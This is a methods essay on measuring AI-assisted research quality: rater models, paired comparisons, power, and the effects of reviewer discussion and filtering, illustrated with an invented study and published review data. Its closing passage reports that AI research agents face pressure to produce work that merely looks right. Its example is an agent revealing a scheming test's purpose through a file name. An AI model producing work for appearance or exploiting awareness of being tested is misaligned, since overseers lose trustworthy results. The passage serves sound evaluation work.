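Suppose a panel has four reviewers from one school and one from another, and the model already allows for severity. Each reviewer's personal preferences and passing accidents have a combined variance of 0.6, as in the invented study. As before, one school (now the majority) sees a 1-point gain from AI assistance and the other a 1-point loss. If the model takes the majority's view as the true quality, the minority reviewer's apparent noise variance is 3.2:

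- 0.6 from preferences and accidents, the same as for everyone else
- 1.6 from school disagreement about individual works
- 1.0 from the opposite view of AI assistance

Weighting reviewers by 1/variance would then give the minority reviewer 4.5 per cent of the total weight instead of 20 per cent. The weighted score would also appear more precise than a simple average, although it mostly excludes one side of a disagreement.

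A model can include the schools explicitly:

score = overall mean + *β* × assisted + *γ* × school + *δ* × assisted × school + quality + severity + residual noise

Here *γ* is the general difference in severity between the schools. It affects the estimate of *β* only if the schools review different shares of the two arms. For example, a school that scores everything 1 point lower might write 40 per cent of the reviews of AI-assisted works and 10 per cent of the reviews of other works. The raw comparison would then put AI-assisted works 0.3 points too low, and the school term would correct this.

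The school-by-assistance coefficient, *δ*, is the difference between the schools' views of AI assistance. Including it changes the answer much more in the example:

| Analysis | Estimated effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Every reviewer counts equally | +0.60 |
| Reviewers weighted by apparent precision | +0.91 |
| School-by-assistance term, schools weighted equally | 0 |
| School-by-assistance term, schools reported separately | +1 and −1 |

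The meaning of *β* now depends on how the analyst codes the schools. If the majority is coded ½ and the minority −½, *β* is the equally weighted average of the two schools' views, 0. If the majority is coded 0 and the minority 1, *β* is the majority's view, +1. Both codings fit the data equally well, but a reader who sees only the coefficient for AI assistance could draw different conclusions depending on which was used.

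These terms do not cover disagreements about individual works, which would still make the minority reviewer look imprecise. Adding a random effect for each combination of school and work would account for these disagreements and give all five reviewers the same noise variance of 0.6. But estimating that effect for the minority school requires at least two of its members to score the same works. With only one, the model cannot separate the school's view from that reviewer's own preferences.

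## Paired comparisons in place of scores

Rater models have to estimate how harsh each reviewer is. Asking a reviewer which of two works is better avoids this problem, because the reviewer applies the same severity to both. Suppose a harsh reviewer would give two papers 3 and 4, and a generous one would give them 6 and 9. Their scores differ in level and spread, but both prefer the second paper. Similarly, Whitehouse and Pollitt point out in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that an exam marker's leniency affects the marks but not which of two scripts looks better. Comparisons are also unaffected by other differences in how reviewers use the scale, as long as the works stay in the same order. This includes the distortions that rater models can't correct.

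Paired comparisons do not remove residual noise, preferences shared within a research school, or bias towards AI-assisted writing. They may also bias reviewers towards whichever work comes first, so a study should randomise the order.

### From preferences to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare things. Each time a person looks at an object, they form an impression that varies at random around the object's true value, and they choose the object that makes the stronger impression. If the impressions follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ and are independent, then:

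probability that *i* beats *j* = Φ((*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ) / (σ√2))

Here *q* is quality, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Residual noise in the invented study has a standard deviation of 1, so a reviewer comparing two works one point apart in quality picks the better one 76 per cent of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which has nearly the same shape and is easier to work with:

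probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ)))

The difference in quality then equals the logarithm of the odds that *i* wins, as Whitehouse and Pollitt explain. A difference of 0 gives *i* a 50 per cent chance of winning, 1 gives 73 per cent and 2 gives 88 per cent. One point in the invented study is roughly 1.2 of these units.

Suppose ten reviewers compare each pair of three works:

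| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | – | 6 |

The model is easiest to fit by hand with strengths, where strength = exp(*q*). The probability that A beats B is then A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. All works start with a strength of 1, and each round updates them with this rule:

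new strength = total wins / sum over opponents of (number of comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength))

In the first round, A's new strength is 15 / (10/2 + 10/2), or 1.5. In the second it is 15 / (10/2.4 + 10/2.1), or 1.68. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the table shows them rescaled to add up to 3 after each round.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
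| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Final | 1.79 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Final, as quality *q* | +0.74 | −0.15 | −0.59 |

The values settle after about eight rounds, when each work's expected wins equal its actual wins. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 71 per cent of the time, B beats C 61 per cent and A beats C 79 per cent. The actual figures were 70, 60 and 80, so a single scale describes these reviewers well.

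As with rater models, a chain of comparisons has to connect all the works. A work that wins every comparison gets an infinite estimated strength unless the model shrinks that estimate towards the average.

### Adding AI assistance, ties and reviewer precision

To estimate the effect of AI assistance, one splits quality into the effect of assistance, *β*, and the work's position *u* within its own arm:

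log odds that *i* beats *j* = *β* × (assistedᵢ − assistedⱼ) + *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ

"Assisted" is 1 or 0, as before. The *β* term cancels in pairs from the same arm, so only pairs from different arms measure *β* directly.

If each work appears in only one pair, its *u* cannot be estimated. The analysis is then an ordinary logistic regression, and *β* is the log odds of the win rate, or 0.41 for a win rate of 60 per cent. Exam boards use this design to compare the difficulty of two exam papers. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* describes studies with several hundred pairs in which each script appears only once, to get as much new information as possible from every judgement. If works appear in several pairs, a model with random effects for *u* would estimate *β* at about 0.6 in the invented study. Both figures describe the same effect, but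 the first is smaller because differences between works within each arm also affect which work wins.

When reviewers can't choose between two pieces of work, a study can forbid ties, count each one as half a win for each side, or model them by assuming that a reviewer declares a tie when the two impressions are closer than some threshold. If the threshold in the invented study is half a point, the assisted work wins 50 per cent of comparisons, loses 31 per cent and ties 19 per cent. A test of whether wins outnumber losses that ignores the ties needs about 170 pairs for 80 per cent power. If reviewers had to choose and tossed a coin in these close cases, the test would need about 210. Allowing ties helps because a tie shows that the gap looked small, but the study should report how many there were.

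Reviewers also differ in precision. The model can multiply the difference in quality by a factor for each reviewer:

probability that reviewer *r* prefers *i* to *j* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵣ × (*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ)))

When two works are one unit apart, a reviewer with a factor of 2 picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, and a reviewer with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62 per cent of the time. A reviewer with a factor of 0 is guessing. As with scores, these factors can make a careful reviewer from a minority school of thought look careless. Essay studies routinely drop judges who fit the model badly. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) mentions a judge who agreed poorly with the others and spent an average of one second per decision. That speed clearly justifies excluding the judge, but poor agreement alone would be a bad reason to exclude an alignment researcher.

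### How many pairs the invented study needs

When a reviewer compares a random AI-assisted work with a random unassisted one, their impression of the assisted work is on average 0.5 points higher. The difference has a variance of 4, of which 2 comes from the quality of the works and 2 from residual noise. The reviewer therefore prefers the assisted work with probability Φ(0.5/2), or about 60 per cent.

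To tell a win rate *p* from 50 per cent with 80 per cent power, a study needs this many independent pairs:

number of pairs = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

The invented study would need about 200 pairs, or 200 works in each arm. With only 20 pairs, the chance of a significant result would be about one in eight.

This is a disappointing number, because scores need fewer works:

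| What reviewers provide, with one reading per work | Works per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Scores, each reviewer reading equal numbers from both arms | 125 |
| A ranking of ten works, five from each arm | about 145 |
| Scores, works assigned at random, severity ignored | 157 |
| A ranking of four works, two from each arm | about 165 |
| A choice between two works, one from each arm | about 200 |

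The methods in the first and last rows remove severity equally well. Their results differ because one records only which work is better, not by how much. In this example, losing that information does more harm than severity does. The variance of severity would have to rise from 0.5 to about 1.2 before separate pairs did as well as uncorrected scores from randomly assigned reviewers. Rankings recover much of the loss, since placing one work first and another ninth gives some information about the gap between them.

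Repeated judgements of the same works add less information than judgements of new ones. Suppose ten reviewers each compare the same 20 pairs, making 200 judgements. Two reviewers who judge the same pair see the same difference in quality, so their answers have a correlation of about one third. The 200 judgements therefore carry as much information about the two arms as 50 independent pairs, and adding more reviewers could never raise this above about 60. Comparing all 20 assisted works with all 20 unassisted ones takes 400 judgements, which are worth about 56 independent pairs because each work appears in 20 of them.

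Sharing reviewers also matters, though usually less. If reviewers' views of AI assistance vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two judgements by the same reviewer of different pairs have a correlation of about 0.04. If ten reviewers each judge 20 separate pairs, their 200 judgements carry about as much information as 117 independent ones. Treating every judgement as independent would therefore make the confidence intervals too narrow in all three cases.

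### Whether people compare more reliably than they score

The calculation assumes that a reviewer's impressions are equally noisy whether the reviewer scores or compares. Advocates of comparative judgement, as this method is called in educational assessment, dispute this. They argue, following Thurstone, that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones. If comparing made impressions much less noisy, the gain could outweigh the information lost by not collecting scores.

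Some evidence supports paired comparisons. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers judged students' short answers. Their accuracy was 73 per cent when they sorted answers into categories and 86 per cent when they compared answers, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80. But the researchers could check short answers against a correct solution, which most alignment research lacks.

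In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education, and found a median reliability of 0.91 by the usual statistic. This is not directly comparable with the 0.3 typical of conference reviews, because the 0.91 describes a scale built from many judgements and the 0.3 describes one review. Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten comparisons per work, and since each comparison involves two works, each work appears in about 20. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 20 conference reviews would have a reliability of 0.90.

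A fairer test holds the number of judgements constant. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 school essays that 16 examiners had compared in random pairs and 17 other examiners had marked. For each real comparison, Benton and Gallacher took the marks that one of the 17 had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. They then fitted the same model to the real and artificial comparisons. Both predicted the students' other English grades about equally well, so putting two essays side by side had not improved the examiners' judgement. The comparisons did better than a single mark because each essay had been compared about 13 times and a statistical model had removed differences in the examiners' severity. Rescaling each examiner's marks alone closed almost half of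 the gap.

Walland and Benton (2026) also measured how long each method took in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. Fifteen examiners compared pairs of essays and ranked packs of ten, and ten examiners gave quick scores out of 10. Each method was used on a different set of 150 essays. On average, comparing a pair took 3.7 minutes, ranking a pack took 31 minutes and giving a quick score took 3.1 minutes. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each method's results and the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

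| Method | Judging time for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quick score per essay | 8 hours | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Three quick scores per essay | 23 hours | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Three packs per essay | 23 hours | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Six comparisons per essay | 27 hours | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Ten comparisons per essay | 46 hours | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Comparisons took twice as long as quick scores to reach the same correlation. Walland and Benton warn that the reliabilities are not strictly comparable across methods, and the differences in correlation between the three methods were not statistically significant. The packs may have done poorly because their essays were harder to predict from. Even ordinary marks on those essays correlated somewhat less with the other essay.

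Reading takes up most of the time spent reviewing a research paper. A reviewer who has read two papers carefully to compare them can score both in a few more minutes, so there is little reason to collect only the preference.

### Scores and rankings at NIPS 2016

The largest set of scores and rankings from the same research reviewers comes from the NIPS 2016 conference. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) report in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* that reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, impact and clarity. After they had finished, the organisers asked them to rank all the papers they had reviewed, and 2,189 did.

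The rankings separated papers that the scores did not. When a reviewer scored two papers, the scores on any one criterion were tied more than 30 per cent of the time, and ties were more common among the better papers. But reviewers did not agree with each other noticeably more often in their rankings than in their scores. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because people who have just scored a set of papers will probably rank them to match. Reviewers' rankings did match their own median scores in about 90 per cent of pairs.

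The exceptions are useful for finding careless reviews or missing criteria. In 55 cases, a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper they had marked as fatally flawed above one they had not. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting scores for the separate criteria and a ranking for overall quality. A study of AI assistance could collect both with almost no extra work.

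### Pairwise review by language models

Recent work on pairwise peer review mostly uses language models as reviewers, since they can make hundreds of thousands of comparisons. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare random pairs of the 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, then ranked the papers with the Bradley–Terry model. The papers this ranking would have accepted averaged 20.0 citations, close to the 19.4 for those the conference accepted. When GPT-4o mini rated papers one at a time, it gave most of them a 6 or a 7, and its choices averaged only 11.4 citations, not far above the 8.6 for a random selection.

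The clustering of ratings is a weakness of scores, but the test did not hold effort constant between the two methods. The scoring method used three reviews and a summary rating per paper, while the comparison method's performance levelled off only after more than 100,000 comparisons, or about 28 per paper. With 1,000 comparisons in total, its ranking did no better than chance. The comparison method also had marked biases that repetition would not average out. It accepted 12 per cent of papers on learning theory, where the human reviewers had accepted 50 per cent, and favoured less novel topics and a small number of prestigious institutions.

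*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trains a model on comparisons from the start, and criticises an earlier pairwise system for depending noticeably on the order of the two papers. It treats scoring and comparing as complementary because scoring examines one paper's content in depth, while comparing places it among other research.

### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

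Comparing excellent papers with terrible ones is mostly a waste of time, so some systems pair works that have done about equally well so far. This adaptive pairing produced some of the highest reliabilities reported for essay marking, but those figures were heavily inflated.

The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, is calculated from the fitted model:

reliability = (variance of the estimated qualities − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated qualities

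The reliability coefficient is too high if the estimates are spread out more than their standard errors account for, and adaptive pairing can cause this. Suppose every reviewer picks winners by tossing a coin. A work that wins its first few comparisons by luck will then be paired with other early winners. It will win about half of those comparisons, as a truly good work would against good opponents, so its estimate stays high. Early losers' estimates stay low for the same reason. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

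Real judgements show the same inflation. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found a reliability of 0.97 for essays compared adaptively, 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, and 0.70 for essays compared in random pairs. Yet the results from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks. In a later analysis of these data, *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* found that the adaptive comparisons alone gave a higher reliability than all the comparisons combined, although adding data should make a scale more reliable. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* defends the method as a whole but accepts that the adaptive part had a problem under certain conditions.

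A safer check is to split the reviewers at random into two groups, fit the model to each group's judgements and correlate the results. The median correlation in Kinnear and colleagues' collection was 0.79. This is somewhat too low for the full set, because each group made only half the judgements, and the Spearman–Brown formula raises it to 0.88.

Disagreement between schools can also inflate the usual reliability statistic. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that the statistic may overstate reliability when raters hold different underlying "truths", and recommends about 41 comparisons per work, twice as many as Kinnear and colleagues recommend. But extra comparisons do not create agreement. In three of the data sets that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, people compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more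 than 100 comparisons per product, perhaps because people like different food.

### No absolute standard

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in quality, so comparisons cannot show whether either arm produced anything worth having. AI-assisted papers could win 60 per cent of the time whether both arms were excellent or both were useless. A laboratory needs a measure of absolute quality to tell whether its AI tools produce usable safety research, or whether both arms have improved when it repeats the comparison a year later.

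One remedy is to include a few reference works of familiar quality, such as published papers, and compare both arms with them. Another is to ask reviewers for an absolute verdict alongside each preference, such as whether the main claim is sound. A preference can't replace that verdict, since NIPS reviewers ranked some fatally flawed papers above others.

### When preferences form a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model puts all works on one line, which may be impossible if reviewers come from different research schools. Suppose three schools of equal size rank three works:

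| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 | A | B | C |
| School 2 | B | C | A |
| School 3 | C | A | B |

Schools 1 and 3 prefer A to B, schools 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and schools 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each work wins one comparison by two to one and loses the other by the same margin, so any ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair. Every reviewer is consistent, but combining their preferences produces a cycle.

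Each work wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model estimates that all three are equally good and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. A reader who saw only these estimates would conclude that the works are equally good or that reviewers can't tell them apart. The problem is visible in the raw table. With 30 comparisons of each pair and results of 20 to 10, a standard test of fit would reject the model (*p* ≈ 0.001).

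A study with three arms, such as unassisted, AI-assisted and fully automated research, can produce a cycle, in which each arm beats one of the others and loses to the other, so there is no overall winner. With only two arms, one wins more often or they tie, so a cycle is impossible.

A mixture of rankings replaces the single scale with several. It assumes that reviewers belong to hidden groups, each with its own qualities for the works:

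probability that *i* beats *j* = sum over groups of (group's share of reviewers × probability that *i* beats *j* in that group)

The fitting procedure alternates between calculating how likely each reviewer is to belong to each group and refitting each group's scale, giving more weight to the reviewers who probably belong to it. Suppose members of each school follow its ranking in 90 per cent of comparisons, and a reviewer prefers A to both B and C. The probability of these two choices is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a member of school 1, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a member of school 2 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a member of school 3. The probability that the reviewer belongs to school 1 is therefore 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.09), or 89 per cent.

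A mixture model can separate groups of reviewers only if each reviewer judges several pairs. If each judges only one, three groups with firm but different opinions can produce the same table as a single group of undecided reviewers. Rankings work better because a ranking of four works contains six preferences from the same person. A mixture model can also find groups in pure noise, so the analyst should check it on held-out comparisons.

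Each group can also have its own *β*. Suppose one school sees a 1-point gain from AI assistance and an equally large school sees a 1-point loss. The first school would prefer the assisted work in 69 per cent of pairs and the second in 31 per cent. The overall win rate would be 50 per cent, and one judgement from each of 200 reviewers could not reveal the split. If 20 reviewers judged ten separate pairs each, most members of the first school would choose the assisted work at least six times, and most members of the second would choose it at most four times.

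## Whether discussion and filtering remove noise or only raise agreement

Rater models and paired comparisons make better use of reviewers' judgements. A study can also try to improve the judgements themselves, by having reviewers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, or by keeping only the judgements that reviewers made with confidence. Both practices tend to raise agreement, but they do not necessarily make the scores more accurate, because reviewers can also agree when they have influenced one another or share an error.

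### Agreement inside and outside the group

Suppose reviewers in the invented study work in pairs, and "quality" means real merit. The table shows how different kinds of discussion would change their scores.

| What happens in the discussion | Correlation between partners | Correlation between members of different pairs | Correlation of one score with merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
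| One partner copies the other | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Both partners adopt their average | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Partners correct each other's passing accidents | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Every reviewer picks up the same new mistake (variance 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Agreement between partners is a poor guide to accuracy. Partners agree perfectly when one copies the other, which doesn't improve accuracy, and also when they average their scores, which improves it considerably. Agreement with people outside the discussion distinguishes these two cases. It is misleading only in the last row, where everyone makes the same mistake, so agreement rises while accuracy falls.

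### TASTE after discussion

TASTE used this outside check. Each pair of researchers had 60 minutes to discuss five sets of proposals before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the other pair, who had discussed separately. The table gives the share of preferences on which held-out reviewers agreed, with the number of preferences in brackets.

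| | All preferences | Strong-confidence preferences only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% (328) | 59% (70) |
| After discussion | 49% (285) | 68% (58) |

The paper's main claim is that discussion and filtering together raised agreement from 53 to 68 per cent. After discussion alone, agreement across all preferences fell from 53 to 49 per cent, when it should have risen if discussion had removed noise from the scores generally. Sampling error could explain the drop, but a true gain of more than about 4 percentage points would be surprising.

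The gain therefore came from researchers sorting their preferences better by confidence. Before discussion, agreement was 59 per cent for strong-confidence preferences and 52 per cent for the rest. Afterwards it was 68 and 44 per cent, so the difference grew from 7 points to 24. One plausible explanation is that researchers learned which of their opinions rested on a misreading or a gap in their knowledge, and adjusted their confidence without improving their average judgement.

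Chance could also explain the rise from 59 to 68 per cent, which is about one standard error even if all the preferences were independent. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion, which Baig and colleagues find reassuring, but one of them supplied 30 of the 58 preferences and improved by only 2 points. Another agreed with the held-out reviewers on all seven of their preferences, and without those seven preferences the 68 per cent would be about 64.

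Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging could replace discussion. They averaged each strong-confidence score from before the discussion with the partner's score. Agreement was 57 per cent, no better than the 59 per cent without averaging, and they concluded that discussion adds information that the separate scores lack. The test is too small to establish this. If scores are normally distributed and the partner's are equally reliable, averaging should raise agreement only from 59 to about 61 per cent, and the 44 preferences available are too few to detect that gain.

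Requiring the scores to differ by at least two points raised agreement further. Among strong-confidence preferences after discussion, it rose from 68 to 83 per cent for proposals on the same problem, though only 18 preferences remained, and from 64 to 79 per cent for proposals on different problems. A large gap was much less informative under other conditions. Before discussion, strong-confidence preferences with such a gap matched those of the held-out reviewers 46 per cent of the time for proposals on the same problem and 59 per cent for proposals on different problems.

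These filters left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Held-out reviewers agreed with the chosen answers 77 per cent of the time on the 85 pairs where they had a preference. Dropping different pairs to meet the cap would have given agreement of 70 to 82 per cent.

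Only 19 of the 540 possible preferences between proposals on the same problem passed the confidence and score-gap filters. One researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the benchmark's answers, and most held-out comparisons went against the official answer on 16 pairs. The 77 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because Baig and colleagues justified the filters by their effect on agreement in the same data. Having new reviewers judge the same 92 pairs would give a less biased estimate.

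### LMCA after discussion

The LMCA raters discussed their scores for longer. To prevent copying, Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only for reasons to do with the text or the argument, not merely because others disagreed. Raters' initial scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the average final rating, and their scores after the meetings were 0.058 to 0.069 away.

Raters seem to have followed the rule. They reduced the great majority of their large disagreements to gaps of 0.3 or less, but did not settle three. One of these was about the meaning of a text, and the raters still found each other's readings implausible at the end. If they had been giving way just to avoid conflict, they would probably have settled these three too. Many of the settled disagreements had mundane causes. For example, raters had often misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique's claims were correct.

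Much of the improvement may not have required discussion. Cooper's rereading had already cut her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. If her final distance was within the group's range of 0.058 to 0.069, then 70 to 85 per cent of her movement towards the average came from rereading. This estimate is rough because her ratings are part of that average.

Unlike TASTE, the LMCA test had no second group that discussed the same critiques separately, so it can't show whether another team would have reached the same ratings.

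### Grant panels that agree with themselves

In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four mock panels of the US National Institutes of Health and gave them the same pool of 25 cancer research grant applications. Three members of a panel read each application and scored it in advance, and the panel then spent about 15 minutes discussing each application in the better-scoring half. The panels' verdicts were further apart than the reviewers' preliminary scores, the opposite of what Pier and colleagues expected.

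*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports an alpha of 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After discussion, alpha was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. In terms of the earlier table, this looks much more like copying than correcting mistakes.

Pier and colleagues trace part of the effect to conversations about what the numbers mean, such as the remark in their title. The scale has nine points, each labelled with an adjective, but nothing specifies how "exceptional" differs from "outstanding", so each panel worked out its own interpretation. The procedure also encourages agreement within a panel. The three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and other members are expected to score within that range or say that they are going outside it.

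The applications were all fairly strong, which would keep agreement between panels low. But this narrow range of quality cannot explain the agreement of 0.67. If the merits of the applications had produced it, other panels reading the same applications should have reached similar scores.

Two earlier experiments had similar results. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study by Fogelholm and colleagues, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of medical care in which reviewers talked in pairs. This raised agreement between partners but not between reviewers from different pairs.

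Reviewers on real grant panels also converge, though nobody can check the result against a second panel. *NIH peer review* found that residual noise and differences in reviewers' severity were both considerably smaller after discussion. Only 43 per cent of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score also changed their scores for the separate criteria, such as significance and approach. The others may have deferred to colleagues or simply not updated the form. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line.

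### Influence without arguments

In a panel meeting, reviewers hear each other's scores and reasons together, so it is hard to tell which changed their minds. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested the effect of scores alone in *Social Influence among Experts*. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), 277 medical school faculty scored 47 early-stage research proposals, then saw scores attributed to anonymous "other reviewers" and decided whether to revise their own. The experimenters had made up the other reviewers' scores, so those scores contained no information about the proposals.

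Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* reports that women were 13.9 per cent more likely than men to change their scores, and that very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24 per cent less often than others. Commentators disagree about how strong the overall effect was. Marginal Revolution answers the question in its headline with "Not so much", while Stelmakh and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of strong social influence.

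Reviewers can reasonably treat a colleague's score as evidence. But if famous reviewers keep their scores and others move towards them, the panel's average gives extra weight to the famous reviewers' opinions, which may be no more accurate. The risk is greater when comparing AI-assisted and unassisted work, because one reviewer who thinks a paper reads like AI output can pass that suspicion to the whole group.

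### Conference discussions

Whoever speaks first might also sway a discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this on 1,544 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICML in 2020. Reviewers disagreed to some extent on every paper, and most of the papers were chosen as likely borderline cases. For a random half, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, and for the rest they asked the most negative. The requests worked, as the reviewers who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

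The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the group where the most positive reviewer was asked to begin the discussion and 25 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what herding, the tendency to follow an early speaker, would produce.

However, the standard deviation of each paper's scores fell from 1.1 to 0.9 after discussion, while the average score across all papers barely changed. This suggests that reviewers mostly moved towards the middle. If each paper's average stays the same, such a discussion makes reviewers look more reliable but doesn't improve a study that compares the average scores of two arms.

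At NeurIPS 2021, two committees discussed the same papers separately, and their average scores correlated hardly better after discussion than before. Discussion may have improved the scores by raising some and lowering others, but if it brought reviewers nearer to a shared view of quality, it did so only slightly.

Longer or better-organised discussions might do more. Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review revised in January 2026, that little causal research has been done on peer review in general.

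### Delphi and IDEA

Structured methods are designed to let experts exchange information with less social pressure. In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. But the reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' study moved towards other reviewers' scores even when those scores were anonymous, so Delphi panels can still converge on the group's average without learning anything.

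In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser then combines the results mathematically. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, so any remaining disagreement stays visible. Baig and colleagues describe their own protocol as similar, but each answer in TASTE comes from a single researcher's revised scores. IDEA would average the revised scores of several people, which would remove more of the remaining noise.

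Baig and colleagues also cite a study by Navajas and colleagues in which the combined answers of a few small groups that had debated were more accurate than the average answer of a large crowd. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly. This is encouraging, but debate may work better for a factual quantity than for the value of a research proposal, where reviewers can't check a wrong argument against anything.

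Several small discussion groups are also more useful than one large one for measuring noise. If six reviewers discuss a paper together, their final scores amount to one joint opinion of unknown reliability, whereas splitting them into three pairs still lets researchers compare the pairs' scores. Keeping the scores from before the discussion takes no extra effort and shows how much each reviewer's score changed.

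### What filtering does to a comparison

Filtering suits a benchmark, which needs questions with clear answers. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether AI models can recognise flawed research designs. They kept 1,099 of 35,209 conference submissions, mainly by discarding papers on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores for soundness. The same filtering would be a mistake in a comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted work, because there the unclear cases are part of the answer.

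Even with perfect reviewers, filtering out close pairs changes what a study measures. In the invented study, a random AI-assisted work is better than a random unassisted one in 64 per cent of pairs, and the assisted work's average advantage over all pairs is 0.5 points. If the study kept only pairs at least 2 points apart, it would discard 82 per cent of all pairs. The assisted work would be better in 79 per cent of the rest, with an average advantage of 1.6 points over those pairs. Those two figures are correct for pairs that are easy to judge, but a laboratory deciding whether to adopt an AI tool needs figures for all its research.

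The distortion is worse if one arm is harder to judge. Imagine that the arms are equally good, each with 10 works one point above average and 10 flawed works one point below it. Polished AI-written prose makes reviewers disagree about some of the flawed assisted works, so fewer of them pass the filter:

| | Good works kept | Flawed works kept | Average quality of works kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +0.33 |
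| Unassisted | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |

The filter has created an advantage of a third of a point for AI assistance, even though every remaining score is right. Filtering could also bias the comparison against AI assistance. If AI tools help researchers pursue unfamiliar ideas, and reviewers disagree about the best of these, filtering would remove some of the strongest assisted work. A study that filters should also report the unfiltered result and how many works each arm lost (here 8 and 4).

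Weighting judgements by confidence has a milder form of the same drawback. It is safer to report the difference between the arms separately for strong, medium and weak judgements. If AI assistance appears to help only where reviewers are unsure, its benefit may be in presentation.

### Errors that all reviewers share

Neither discussion nor filtering can remove an error that every reviewer makes. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be more common when reviewing research by AI agents than human research, because agents are under pressure to produce work that looks right and make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Future alignment research may also contain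 arguments that no human can follow, and reviewers will have more of it to read.

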